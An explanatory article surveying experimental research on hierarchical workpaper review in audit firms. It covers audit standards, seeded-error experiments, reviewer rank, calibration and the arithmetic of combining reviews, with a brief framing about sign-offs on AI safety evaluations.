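# Experimental research on hierarchical review in audit firms, and its lessons for sign-offs on AI safety evaluations

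## What is hierarchical review in an audit firm, and how do researchers study it?

Hierarchical review is how an audit firm checks its own work. In an audit, accountants from outside a company examine its financial statements and publish an opinion on whether they are fair. Junior team members do most of the detailed tests. A more senior colleague then reads their work, asks questions about it, and either approves it or sends it back. On a large audit, this happens several times before a partner, usually one of the firm's owners, signs the audit report.

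Since the 1980s, accounting researchers have run experiments on hierarchical review to learn which errors reviewers catch and how people work when they expect a review. Most of these experiments used practising auditors. Review takes up to 30% of an audit supervisor's time, according to earlier studies cited in *Coaching Today's Auditors*, an experimental paper on how reviewers train their juniors.

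### One workpaper, from staff auditor to partner

One common audit test is the search for unrecorded liabilities. A company may leave bills out of its year-end accounts, deliberately or through disorganization, and so appear to owe less than it does. To find these bills, a staff auditor (the lowest rank) goes through the payments the company made in the weeks after year-end. For each large payment, the auditor pulls the invoice and checks when the goods arrived. If they arrived before year-end, the company already owed the money and should have recorded the debt in that year's accounts.

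The staff auditor records the procedures done, the evidence found and the conclusion drawn in a workpaper. The conclusion might be that the company has left out nothing large enough to matter to a reader of its accounts. In this example the staff auditor is the preparer, the person who does the work, documents it and reaches a first conclusion.

The senior, who runs the audit day to day, is usually the first reviewer. Seniors tend to read closely, tracing figures back to invoices, and write review notes, which are questions or instructions for the preparer. For example, the senior might ask why the sample of payments stops at the end of January. The preparer answers or does more testing, and the senior signs off. The manager, who often has several audits running at once, reads next and is better placed to ask whether the result fits with what the team found elsewhere, such as in the company's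 legal bills. The partner concentrates on the matters that bear on the opinion, and by then several pages of testing may have been reduced to one line in a summary memo.

An engagement quality reviewer must also agree before the report goes out. This reviewer is a partner or someone of equal standing, sometimes from another firm, who took no part in the audit. The reviewer talks to the partner and the team, reads selected documents and judges the most important decisions. The reviewer may never see the workpaper on unrecorded liabilities unless somebody has marked that area as a significant risk.

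Firms vary how they assign reviews. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that firms were by then delegating more review tasks to seniors and involving more staff auditors in reviewing.

### What the standards require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States. Under its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, a reviewer should evaluate whether team members performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. A reviewer can often tell whether the work was documented by looking at the page, but to judge whether the results support the conclusions, the reviewer has to think about what the test could and could not have found.

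The partner may ask others to help with supervision but remains fully responsible. Before the firm releases the report, the partner must personally read enough of the file to determine, among other things, that the significant judgments were appropriate and that sufficient evidence supports the report. How closely anyone supervises the work should depend on the risk of a serious misstatement and the skill of the person doing it.

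Audit firms use their own hierarchy of ranks to organise the supervision that AS 1201 requires. The standard does not contain the words "senior" or "manager", and a firm could in principle have fewer or more ranks.

Many countries outside the United States follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2022, and the AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021) reproduces its text. The international standard comes closer to prescribing a hierarchy, because firms must plan for more experienced team members to review the work of less experienced ones. The partner must review the documentation of significant matters and judgments at suitable points during the audit, but need not read the whole file. Firms may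 decide whether reviewers read every workpaper or a selection. They may also review in less detail when the same person did the same work the year before and little has changed, so the standard permits some reliance on the preparer. If team members disagree with each other or with the quality reviewer, the partner may not date the report until the disagreement is resolved.

The rules are stricter about who may serve as the quality reviewer. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer needs the knowledge and competence to have led the audit, must be independent of the company, and may not have been its engagement partner in either of the two preceding audits (some firms are exempt from that last rule). To stay objective, the reviewer should not make decisions for the team. The client may use the audit report only after the reviewer gives "concurring approval", and the reviewer may not give it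 while aware of a significant deficiency, such as a failure to obtain enough evidence or a wrong overall conclusion.

PCAOB standards require such a review for every audit. The international rule, as the IAASB (2026) summarises it, requires one for audits of listed entities, audits where law or regulation demands it, and any other audits the firm selects.

Under *SQMS 2*, from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body, a quality reviewer does not evaluate whether the entire audit complies with professional standards. The reviewer also does not replace anyone below, and the partner remains as responsible as before for supervising the team and reviewing its work. The quality review is therefore not another complete check on the staff auditor's testing.

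Amendments to four paragraphs of AS 1220 take effect on December 15, 2026, but the published amended version keeps the rule against making decisions for the team and the two-audit gap. QC 1000, a new standard on how each firm manages its overall quality, takes effect the same day. The PCAOB (2026) adopted the last amendments to QC 1000 on September 9, and *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them on November 2. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025) apply to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, and follow from new definitions of "listed entity" and "public interest entity" in the international ethics code for accountants.

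### What review is for

Review should, above all, keep the firm from signing an inappropriate opinion. For example, if the search for liabilities was not thorough enough, a reviewer needs to notice while the team can still extend it.

The file also has to be defensible later. Inspectors, or lawyers if the client collapses, may read it long after the audit, when the preparer may have left the firm. AS 1220 requires the quality reviewer's own records to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the reviewer did.

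Review is also how firms train people. *Coaching Today's Auditors* cites figures that put coaching at about a fifth of the time supervisors spend on review, or at most about 6% of their total time. Reviewers teach preparers more by asking probing questions in their notes than by dictating corrections. They also judge the preparer's ability as they review, and their judgment can affect appraisals and promotions. Preparers know this, so they have a reason to tailor workpapers to a particular reviewer's preferences, which researchers call stylization.

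### Mechanical and conceptual errors

Researchers usually sort the errors in a workpaper into two kinds. A mechanical error is a slip in carrying out or recording the work. In the search for unrecorded liabilities, the staff auditor might add up the unpaid invoices incorrectly, or leave out the cross-reference that links a payment to its invoice. A careful reader can find these errors by checking that the workpaper is consistent and matches its supporting documents.

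A conceptual error is a mistake of reasoning. Suppose the staff auditor draws the sample from the company's list of recorded debts, checks every item against its invoice, finds no discrepancy and concludes that the list is complete. The checks and arithmetic are correct, but a bill that the company left off the list could never have entered the sample, so the test cannot support the conclusion. To see this, a reviewer has to ask what the test was for.

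The boundary between mechanical and conceptual errors is not always sharp. A wrong cut-off date may be a typing slip, or it may show that the preparer misunderstood which period mattered. Still, the distinction affects how firms might divide the work of review. Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, reported that the advice in the auditing literature was for seniors to look for mechanical errors and managers for conceptual ones, while surveys suggested that it was common for each level to look for both. Which approach is better matters because managers' time is expensive and, as Bamber and Ramsay noted in a summary for practitioners, managers spend more than half of it on review.

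### How researchers study review

Researchers would struggle to study review by watching real audits and counting what reviewers catch, because the right answer is rarely known. When a reviewer approves a workpaper with a hidden flaw, the file looks just like one without a flaw. A few failures surface later through a bankruptcy or corrected accounts, but they are unrepresentative. For many judgments, such as how much of its customers' debt a company will never collect, even hindsight may not show what a reasonable auditor should have concluded at the time. Firms also review the riskiest work most closely, so heavily reviewed areas may contain more errors even where review works well.

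Field evidence is still useful for showing how review works in practice. *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review*, a study of seniors and managers in the public sector, found that the hours spent on review varied with the reviewer's personal style and with circumstances such as company size and time pressure. Such data cannot show how many errors the reviewers missed. In the PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, staff who looked back at the effects of AS 1220 found that quality reviewers had become involved earlier in audits, and they saw some signs of better audits after the standard took effect. But they stated that their analysis gave no causal evidence, since other things may have changed in the same years.

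Real workpapers don't come with a list of their errors, so experimenters build a workpaper for an invented client, plant errors in it and ask auditors to review it. They can then calculate the share of these seeded errors that each reviewer finds, separately for mechanical and conceptual errors. A careful study also counts false alarms, since a reviewer who questions every line will find every error. In a doctoral dissertation that used seeded errors, Carrasco (2016) found that staff auditors who had first prepared basic audit tasks later spotted more mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. Detection rates depend on which errors the researcher plants, so comparisons between groups who read the same file are more reliable than any single percentage.

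Random assignment allows researchers to make causal claims. They give otherwise identical materials to groups formed by chance and change one feature, such as a deadline. If the groups then differ by more than luck would produce, the feature is the likely cause. *Coaching Today's Auditors* varied two features at once. In the experiment, 132 audit seniors reviewed a search for unrecorded liabilities that contained seeded errors. The preparer worked either in the reviewer's own office or in an international one, and was either likely or unlikely to return to the same audit the next year. Each senior saw only one of the four versions. The seniors identified more with preparers from their own office and put more effort into developing the preparers they identified with. They also coached preparers more when they expected to work with them again.

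In the same study, reviewers who focused more on coaching also found more of the seeded errors. This result deserves less weight because the researchers had not instructed some reviewers to coach and others not to, and the ones who coached took longer over the review. Extra time or conscientiousness might explain both the coaching and the errors found.

Researchers write seeded files themselves, so studies that use them show little about how real preparers and reviewers affect each other. To study that, researchers use matched pairs, in which one auditor works through a case and writes it up, and a second auditor reviews that write-up. The researcher can then follow a mistake from one person to the next and see whether the reviewer's final judgment ends up closer to the right answer or to the preparer's. This design requires two auditors for every observation. Reviewers also read files of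 uneven quality, so a poor result may reflect a hard file more than a weak reviewer.

Nominal teams take fewer resources to study. People review the same file separately, and the researcher then combines their results, counting an error as found if anyone in the team found it. How many errors a team finds depends partly on how much its members' finds overlap. Suppose a senior finds 50% of the seeded errors and a manager finds 40%. If their finds are independent, the pair misses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the errors and catches 70%. If the manager finds only errors that the senior also found, the pair catches 50%, the same as the senior alone. Comparing senior-manager pairs with pairs of seniors also helps to separate the value of a different rank from the value of a second reviewer. Nominal teams leave out the influence that reviewers have on each other. In a real audit, the manager knows that the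 senior has already approved the file, and may read it less warily for that reason.

The same questions arise when AI developers run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or whether its safeguards work. The people who run these tests also write up their results for colleagues who approve them in turn, and nobody can be sure when signing what the tests have missed.

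## Is a reviewed judgment more accurate than one auditor's judgment?

A reviewed judgment is usually more accurate than one auditor's judgment. In the first experiments, however, two seniors working together did as well as a senior whose work a manager had reviewed. That result is a problem for firms, because a manager's time costs more than a senior's. Much of the explanation is that two people's errors partly cancel, so almost any second opinion helps.

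### How much single auditors disagree

Review can only improve judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers first looked for error by studying how auditors disagreed. In the standard task, the auditor reads a list showing which controls over a client's payroll are present and which are absent. One such control is having different people prepare the payroll and pay it out. The auditor then rates the whole system, often from 1 (extremely weak) to 6.

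Haron (1996), in *Internal and External Auditors*, reviews two decades of research on auditors' judgments. In a 1974 study by Ashton, 63 auditors rated 32 internal control systems, and two auditors' ratings correlated at about 0.70 on average. When the same auditors repeated the task two weeks later, their new ratings correlated at 0.81 with their earlier ones. Some of the apparent disagreement between auditors therefore came from auditors' inconsistency with themselves.

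Auditors agreed less on other tasks. Joyce (1976) asked 35 auditors to budget hours for checking what customers owed a client, and the average correlation between auditors was 0.37. Reckers and Taylor (1979) gave 30 auditors a more realistic questionnaire with 36 questions and found a correlation of 0.16, though none of their five cases was extreme, which tends to lower a correlation.

Most of these ratings had no right answer to compare them with, so researchers often measured consensus, which is how closely auditors' ratings agree. Consensus is a weak substitute for accuracy because auditors who share a misconception will agree and all be wrong.

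### Two experiments with managers and seniors

In *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditor Judgments*, Trotman and Yetton (1985) used the payroll task to study review. Audit managers and seniors first evaluated 15 sets of payroll controls alone. According to Chung (1997), in *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment*, Trotman and Yetton then randomly assigned them to groups in which managers acted as reviewers, and let them keep a copy of their first evaluations. For comparison, the researchers averaged the ratings of nominal teams, whose members had worked separately.

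Reviewed ratings varied less than the ratings of single auditors. But auditors who interacted reached no higher consensus than nominal teams, whose members worked separately, and a manager's review was no better than two seniors agreeing on a rating together.

Trotman (1985), in *The Review Process and the Accuracy of Auditor Judgments*, turned from consensus to accuracy. Auditors estimated the expected dollar error in a client's inventory and the total hours the audit would need. Reviewed estimates were more accurate than those of single auditors, but again no more accurate than those of two seniors working together. In this study, interacting pairs did better than nominal teams. Chung describes the nominal teams as a manager and a senior from the same firm, and the interacting pairs as two seniors from the same firm. If that is right, the more junior pairs did better. The two groups also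 differed in both rank and discussion, so the comparison cannot show how much discussion alone contributed.

Another weakness of both experiments is that the same auditors judged each case alone first and in a group afterwards. Chung, following a 1991 paper by Iselin, warns that people may do better the second time because they have already practised. This matters more for the comparison between single auditors and reviewed work than for the comparison between review and pairs of seniors, because review and pairs both came second.

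Chung argues that the manager's rank added so little in the payroll study because the task was well understood and well structured, which left the best member of a group little room to outperform the others. Haron's review fits this explanation. Ashton found that agreement between auditors differed little with experience. Hamilton and Wright, whose 1977 sample included auditors with up to 28 years in the job, found slightly less agreement among the more experienced. If managers are no better than seniors at rating payroll controls, a manager's review adds only a second opinion, which another senior could provide at lower cost.

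Two seniors who talk may also learn from each other. In two experiments on estimation outside auditing, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people became more accurate individually as they interacted. Once the researchers allowed for that improvement, the group's judgment was no better than an average of its members' judgments. Perhaps the seniors in the 1985 experiments improved in the same way, and a manager's authority over the answer added nothing more. Ramsay (1994) later offered a different explanation for the result, that managers and seniors are good at finding different kinds of errors.

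### What averaging can and cannot fix

Suppose two auditors each estimate how much of the debt owed by a client's customers will never be paid. Each estimate is the right figure plus a shared bias *b*, which might come from the firm's training, plus an individual error. The individual errors each have standard deviation *s*, and their correlation is *r*.

The average of the two estimates has variance (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, which simplifies to s²(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are independent (*r* = 0) and leaves it unchanged if the auditors always make the same error (*r* = 1). The shared bias stays at *b* in either case, because both estimates contain all of it.

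The root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is the usual way to combine the bias and the variance. For two auditors it is √(b² + s²(1 + r)/2). The table gives an invented example, in thousands of dollars, with *s* = 10 and *b* = 5.

| Whose estimate | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Average of two, r = 0.6 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
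| Average of very many, r = 0.6 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Average of two, r = 0 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Average of very many, r = 0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

When auditors' errors correlate at 0.6, adding a second auditor reduces the error by less than a tenth, and two independent auditors are more accurate than any number of auditors like these. In this example, a firm would gain more from making one reviewer independent than from adding more levels of review. Even an unlimited number of independent auditors would be off by 5.

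An earlier experiment shows how much of the gain in consensus comes from averaging alone. Haron reports that in 1983 Trotman, Yetton and Zimmer asked 105 auditing students to rate 32 payroll systems, each with ten controls. Most of the students had at least three years' work experience. The average correlation was 0.56 between individual students' ratings, 0.69 between averages of two students' ratings, and 0.79 between averages of three.

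The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard statistical result, gives the expected correlation between averages of *k* people's ratings when individual ratings correlate at *c*: kc/(1 + (k − 1)c). With *c* = 0.56, it predicts 0.72 for pairs and 0.79 for groups of three. (Here *c* is the correlation between whole ratings, which includes real differences between the payroll systems, whereas *r* above concerns only the errors.) The students' gain in consensus was therefore about what averaging alone would produce. Chung reports that when the students met to discuss the cases, they did not outperform the averages.

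The averaged ratings also reflected more of the evidence. Individual students' ratings depended on about five of the ten controls, while averages of three ratings depended on nearly eight. People overlook different things, so even a mechanical average can reflect more of the file than any one person's rating.

In a 1977 analysis that Chung summarises, Einhorn and colleagues compared groups that average their members' judgments with groups that identify their best member and adopt that person's judgment. Which method works better depends on the size of the bias relative to the spread of individual judgments, which is 5/10, or 0.5, in the example above. Averaging works well when this ratio is low, but when it is high, the average is some way from the truth and the group gains more from finding its most accurate member.

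Task complexity may explain why interaction helped in the inventory study but not in the payroll study. Bonner (1994) notes that Trotman chose a seemingly complex task because complexity tends to increase systematic bias, which review can then correct. But nobody measured how complex the task was, and the two studies also scored answers differently.

Hierarchical review can be seen as choosing the group's best member in advance. The manager has the last word because the firm expects the manager to be right more often. That works only where higher-ranking auditors are better at the particular task, and Chung cites Iselin's warning that groups can mistake experience for expertise. The students in the 1983 experiment had no ranks and could not identify their best member.

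### Why a reviewer is not an independent second judge

The best results in the table depend on the auditors' errors being unrelated, but a reviewer's errors are rarely unrelated to the preparer's. The reviewer has usually seen the preparer's answer before forming a view, which makes it hard to estimate a figure independently. The reviewer also depends on the evidence that the preparer chose to collect. If the preparer never asked about a disputed invoice, both of them will judge the debt without knowing about the dispute. They may also have had the same training and heard the same explanations from the client.

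A reviewer with an independent view may still give it too little weight. Suppose the reviewer in the example starts from the preparer's figure and moves only a fifth of the way towards their own. The final figure is then 80% the preparer's and 20% the reviewer's, and its root-mean-square error is 9.6, compared with 8.7 for an equal average. With the same knowledge, the anchored reviewer loses more than a third of the possible gain in accuracy.

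A reviewer's agreement with a figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviewer may have checked only whether anything looked wrong. Two auditors reaching the same figure separately is stronger evidence, because each has tested it.

The 1985 payroll experiment probably gave review a better chance of improving accuracy than it has in practice, because the managers had rated the cases themselves, in writing, before they reviewed anything. On a real audit, a manager seldom does the preparer's test before reading the result.

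How reviewers and preparers communicate also affects how independent the final judgment is. Kent, Arnold and Schmee (2003), in *The Effect of "Team" versus "Group" Audit Format Characteristics on Risk Assessments*, studied 124 auditors from 30 local American firms, in 31 groups of a partner, a manager, a senior and a staff auditor. In three scenarios, each auditor first stated alone how confident they would need to be in a client's claim before they stopped work on it. Some groups then talked until they agreed. Others exchanged written justifications and did not have to agree, which is closer to traditional review.

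The partners' final judgments moved further towards their subordinates' preferences when the groups talked until they agreed. The scenarios had no correct answer, so this does not show that talking made the partners less accurate. A partner who moves may have learned something, but once the partner has joined a consensus, the signatures no longer all represent separate opinions. The experiment also changed discussion and the need to agree at the same time, so either could have caused the difference.

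### What a reviewer can add beyond an average

A reviewer can do better than an average by noticing what the preparer has neglected. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, summarises research showing that preparers mainly look for evidence that confirms their explanation. Someone who did not reach the original conclusion may more easily remember the evidence against it.

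Libby and Trotman (1993) tested this in *The review process as a control for differential recall of evidence*. According to Ballou, reviewers who had evaluated the information behind a preparer's conclusion recalled more evidence against the conclusion than for it.

If preparers and reviewers lean in opposite directions, their errors could be negatively correlated. With *r* = −0.4 in the invented example, the average of their judgments would have a root-mean-square error of 7.4, lower than the error for two independent auditors. Libby and Trotman's result is consistent with a negative correlation but doesn't establish one. A reviewer may remember a fact that conflicts with the preparer's conclusion and still give it too little weight, or may become so suspicious that they overturn sound conclusions.

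Working with colleagues can also improve a reviewer's memory. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson, which Chung describes, auditors reviewed an entry-level colleague's workpapers and returned to the task an hour or a day later. Those who then worked with others recalled more of the file, and more accurately, than those who worked alone. They were also overconfident, which is a risk if a manager reads confident answers less closely.

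Review can also widen the range of explanations that a team considers. Suppose a client's profit margin rises unexpectedly, and the preparer accepts the client's explanation that a supplier cut its prices. The margin might also have risen because the client recorded next year's sales early or left out some costs. Averaging opinions about the supplier's prices won't reveal either problem, so someone has to think of these other explanations and test them.

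Ismail and Trotman (1995), in *The impact of the review process in hypothesis generation tasks*, found that review led auditors to generate more hypotheses of this kind. Each extra hypothesis takes time to test, and it is useful only if it is plausible and somebody follows it up. But if the true cause is missing from the list, the team may do every test correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Chung found a similar advantage for groups that judged whether a company could stay in business. Groups and individuals weighed the information they used equally well, but groups identified more signs of trouble and more mitigating factors.

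Reviewers seem less able to correct errors caused by the order of the evidence. Suppose one auditor learns that a customer has always paid on time, and then that it has lost its biggest contract, while a colleague learns the same facts in reverse order. The first auditor will tend to be more pessimistic about collecting the debt, because people often give too much weight to the latest item, a tendency psychologists call a recency effect. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out a model in which order matters only when the evidence is mixed.

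In *Recency effects in belief revision*, Messier and Tubbs (1994) examined whether experience and review reduce the recency effect. More experienced auditors showed less of it in their own judgments. When auditors reviewed a subordinate's judgment that already contained a recency effect, the researchers found only weak support for the idea that experience and review together reduce it. Review therefore seems to offer a partial correction at best. One possible reason is that a reviewer who reads the file in the preparer's order finishes on the same item and so shares the preparer's bias.

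Face-to-face groups may do better than auditors working alone. In *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003), experienced auditors from large US firms judged whether a company could stay in business. Auditors who worked alone were swayed by recency, the tendency to give more weight to the latest evidence, but recency was not an important influence on groups. It would be risky to assume that ordinary review has the same benefit, because group members can challenge each other's reading of the evidence while they are still making up their minds, whereas a reviewer who receives a finished workpaper sees the preparer's conclusion together with the evidence for it. *Group judgment and decision making in auditing*, a survey by Trotman, Bauer and Humphreys (2015), treats hierarchical review separately from brainstorming and consultation.

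## Which errors do reviewers catch, and what does each level of review add?

In most experiments, a reviewer working alone finds at most half of the seeded errors. A second level of review usually catches errors that the first level missed, partly because auditors of different ranks tend to notice different kinds of error. The benefit is smaller when the reviewers don't know the client's industry, and smaller again when they work as a real team.

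### How many errors a reviewer finds

*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises earlier experiments and concludes that reviewers rarely find more than 50% of the seeded errors, even in highly simplified files.

The 132 seniors in *Coaching Today's Auditors* found an average of 1.17 of three errors, or 39%. They were reviewing a search for unrecorded liabilities, and 96% of them had prepared or reviewed one before. The preparer had switched invoice details between items in the sample, failed to note that one expense should have been split over two periods, and left out a payment large enough to require testing. A reviewer could find the switched details and the missing payment by comparing the workpaper with the lists and invoices that came with it.

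Novices find far fewer errors. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, Carrasco (2016) analysed reviews by 67 master's students in accounting, who found on average about one of the eight errors in a file on a company's investments. Carrasco classed five of the errors as mechanical, including a proposed adjustment with the debit and credit reversed, and three as conceptual. In one of the conceptual errors, the preparer had signed off the valuation of commercial paper (short-term corporate debt) after testing what the client paid for it but not what it was worth at year-end.

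The students found about 10% of the mechanical errors and 17% of the conceptual ones. The conceptual errors in this file may have been easier to spot, so the difference does not show that novices are generally better at finding conceptual errors. The research on rank avoids this problem by comparing how different groups of reviewers do on the same errors.

Detection rates in real audits could be higher than in experiments, because reviewers know the client and can question the preparer. They could also be lower, because real files are much longer and reviewers are not taking part in a study.

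### Different ranks notice different errors

Ramsay (1994) compared managers and seniors as reviewers. In Ballou's summary, managers were better at detecting conceptual errors and seniors mechanical ones. This gives firms a reason to use both ranks even if managers find no more errors in total than seniors.

Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower. Seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately than staff auditors, and staff auditors identified mechanical errors more accurately than seniors. Together with Ramsay's results, this suggests that auditors review more conceptually as they rise from staff to senior to manager.

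Harding and Trotman also combined individual reviews into pairs. Pairs of one staff auditor and one senior outperformed pairs of two seniors and pairs of two staff auditors. The result suggests that involving staff auditors in review may do more than save money, because a junior reviewer can find errors that a second senior would miss.

Researchers cannot assign rank at random, however. Managers have spent longer in auditing than seniors, their firms chose to promote them, and they do different daily work. These comparisons show what people at each rank tend to find, which helps a firm decide who should review a file, but they don't show why the ranks differ.

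One explanation is that auditors at different ranks organise their knowledge of errors differently. For example, one auditor might group errors by the document they appear in, and another by their effect on the accounts. Harding (2010), in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*, tested this explanation with staff auditors, seniors and managers. The ranks did differ, and the differences were associated with how well reviewers identified conceptual errors. They were not associated with how well reviewers identified mechanical errors, although earlier researchers had assumed they would be.

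Memory may also matter. In a 1990 study by Moeckel, which Ballou describes, less experienced auditors more often failed to connect pieces of evidence they had received separately. A reviewer who can't make these connections will miss many conceptual errors, because each page may look fine by itself. More experienced auditors tended to make a different mistake, altering what they remembered to fit what they already knew.

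The reason junior auditors do better on mechanical errors is less clear. They may benefit from having recently done the same procedures. Carrasco's experiment only partly supports this idea. When students worked with a more senior person in the room, those who had first prepared similar work found an average of 1.14 mechanical errors, compared with 0.38 for those who had only reviewed. Preparing first did not help students who worked alone (0.26 compared with 0.33).

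Managers may also be able to find wrong sums but seldom look for them because they expect someone else to have checked. *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review* found that seniors and managers differed in how extensively they reviewed and in how they divided their time between forming an opinion and documentation, which is at least compatible with this explanation.

### The arithmetic of a second review

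Two auditors' estimates have to be averaged or otherwise reconciled, but an error needs only one person to find it. Suppose the first reviewer catches a share *d* of all errors, and the second catches a share *c* of the errors that the first missed. Together they catch

d + (1 − d)c.

If the first reviewer catches 60% of errors, 40% remain. A second reviewer who independently catches 50% of errors will find half of those, which brings the total caught to 80%. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed, the total is 68%.

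In both cases, the second reviewer could find 50% of all errors when reading the file alone. A firm that tests its reviewers one at a time therefore learns how good each of them is, but not how many errors each would catch that the others miss.

Further levels work the same way. If a third reviewer catches 20% of what the first two missed, the total rises from 68% to 74.4%. In practice *c* will probably fall from one level to the next, because the remaining errors are hard to see. The 80% figure is optimistic even for two reviewers who never speak to each other, because an error that is hard for one to see is likely to be hard for the other to see too.

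The formula also helps to show how much a difference in rank between reviewers matters. As an invented example, suppose a file contains equal numbers of mechanical and conceptual errors. A senior catches 60% of the mechanical errors and 40% of the conceptual ones, while a manager catches 40% of the mechanical errors and 60% of the conceptual ones. Within each kind, whether one reviewer catches an error is independent of whether the other does.

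| Reviewers | Mechanical errors caught | Conceptual errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One senior | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| One manager | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Two seniors | 84% | 64% | 74% |
| Two managers | 64% | 84% | 74% |
| A senior and a manager | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Adding a second reviewer of the same rank raises the total by 24 percentage points, and choosing one of a different rank adds only 2 more. In a symmetrical example like this one, the advantage of mixing ranks is half the square of the gap between the two detection rates (0.2²/2 = 0.02). If the rates were 70% and 30%, the advantage would be 8 points. Mixing ranks would also help more if people of the same rank shared blind spots, but the example assumes they don't.

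The total gives every error equal weight. If conceptual errors are more likely to lead a firm to sign a wrong opinion, the firm might prefer two managers, who catch 84% of them in this example, to a mixed pair, who catch 76%. Harding and Trotman found that mixed pairs did best, but that finding alone does not establish which errors are most harmful for a firm to miss.

### Should each level look only for its own kind of error?

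If seniors are better at catching mechanical errors and managers at catching conceptual ones, it seems efficient to let each concentrate on what they do best. Another argument for this is that people's attention is limited. Ballou points out that a reviewer has to consider whether the workpaper is legible, accurate and internally consistent, how it fits with the rest of the audit, and whether the client and the preparer are competent and truthful. A manager who doesn't have to check the arithmetic should have more attention left for the reasoning.

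Bamber and Ramsay (1997) tested specialized review by asking 35 managers and 39 seniors to review a realistic set of workpapers. Half of the auditors did specialized reviews, in which seniors concentrated on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones. The other half looked for both kinds. The combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than the reviews of either rank alone, which supports having more than one level. But the specialists were significantly less accurate than the auditors who looked for both kinds of error.

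Bamber and Ramsay studied the efficiency of review in *The Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review on Review Efficiency* (1999), and a journal published the research in 2000. Their *Research Summary 13* (2001) reports that specialists of both ranks took longer on average and had a higher error rate. The extra time is surprising, since a specialist has fewer things to look for.

The participants in this paper were also 35 managers and 39 seniors, all from one firm. Because the numbers match, both papers seem to use the same reviews, so it is safer to count them as one experiment than as a result and its replication.

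When reviewers specialize, the pair can miss more errors even if neither reviewer becomes less accurate, because only one of them looks for each error. In the invented example, a senior and a manager who both look for everything catch 76% of the errors. If each looks only for the kind they are better at catching, the pair catches 60%. For the pair to catch 76% again, specializing would have to raise each reviewer's detection rate for that kind from 60% to 76%.

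Specialists might do worse because finding mechanical errors can lead reviewers to conceptual ones. For example, a cross-reference may be missing because nobody did the test, and a reviewer who treats the omission as clerical will not discover this. Specialists may also spend time deciding whether a problem is of the kind they are supposed to report. Bamber and Ramsay's results do not confirm either explanation.

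Reviewers at the time commonly looked for both kinds of error, so specialized review was probably unfamiliar to the specialists, which may also have affected the results. Auditors who had trained for it and practised it for a year might do better than those who tried it once in an experiment. Bamber and Ramsay nevertheless advised firms to be cautious about specialization and to have both seniors and managers look for both kinds of error.

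A firm can follow that advice and still choose reviewers with different strengths. For example, it can assign a senior and a manager because they tend to notice different errors, but ask each to report whatever they find.

### Industry knowledge and real teams

The experiments on rank mostly leave open how much a reviewer needs to know about the client's business. In *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) had seniors and managers review work both inside and outside their industry specialty. The researchers also compared nominal teams of seniors and managers with real teams.

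Inside their industry, seniors and managers each added something to the nominal team. Seniors detected more mechanical errors and managers detected more conceptual ones, so their finds did not simply overlap. Gold and colleagues report that industry specialists in this study detected 75% of the errors that were common in their industry, well above the usual rate. (They also cite the study for detection rates below 50% in somewhat more realistic settings, so 75% is closer to a best case than to a typical one.)

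The auditors were not effective at detecting errors outside their industry. A manager's general experience was apparently a poor substitute for knowing what the accounts of a bank or a hospital, for example, should look like. This limits what a firm can conclude from Ramsay's results, because a manager adds a different kind of scrutiny to a review only if the manager knows the subject.

Real teams also did worse than nominal ones. In their own industry, they detected fewer mechanical errors but did about as well on conceptual errors. Outside it, they detected fewer of both. Something about working together must have made the real teams miss some errors that their members would have caught alone.

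One plausible reason is that managers who review alone catch some of the mechanical errors that seniors miss, but managers who follow a senior, without being told to, leave those errors to the senior and concentrate on the reasoning. That would explain why specialist teams caught fewer mechanical errors but not fewer conceptual ones.

This means *c* in the formula is lower for a real second reviewer than for the same person working alone. The estimates from nominal teams, including Harding and Trotman's mixed pairs, are therefore better guides to what a combination of reviewers could find than to what it will find in an ordinary audit. A firm could recover some of the difference by having people review separately before they see each other's notes, though it would pay for the duplicated checks.

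### Overconfident reviewers

Reviewers decide when to stop looking for errors based on how much they think they have missed. Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy "calibration". If a well-calibrated reviewer is 80% sure of each of 50 judgments, about 40 will be right.

Harding, Hughes and Trotman measured the calibration of staff auditors and seniors in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*. The reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about workpaper errors, and their calibration did not differ by rank or between mechanical and conceptual errors. Seniors may be better than staff auditors at finding conceptual errors, but they seem no better at knowing how far to trust their own judgments.

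This is also a problem for the next reviewer. Suppose a senior has caught 60% of the errors but believes the figure is 90%. A manager who accepts that belief will expect 10% of the errors to remain, when 40% do, and may plan too short a review. The manager would make this mistake even if they had judged the senior's general ability correctly.

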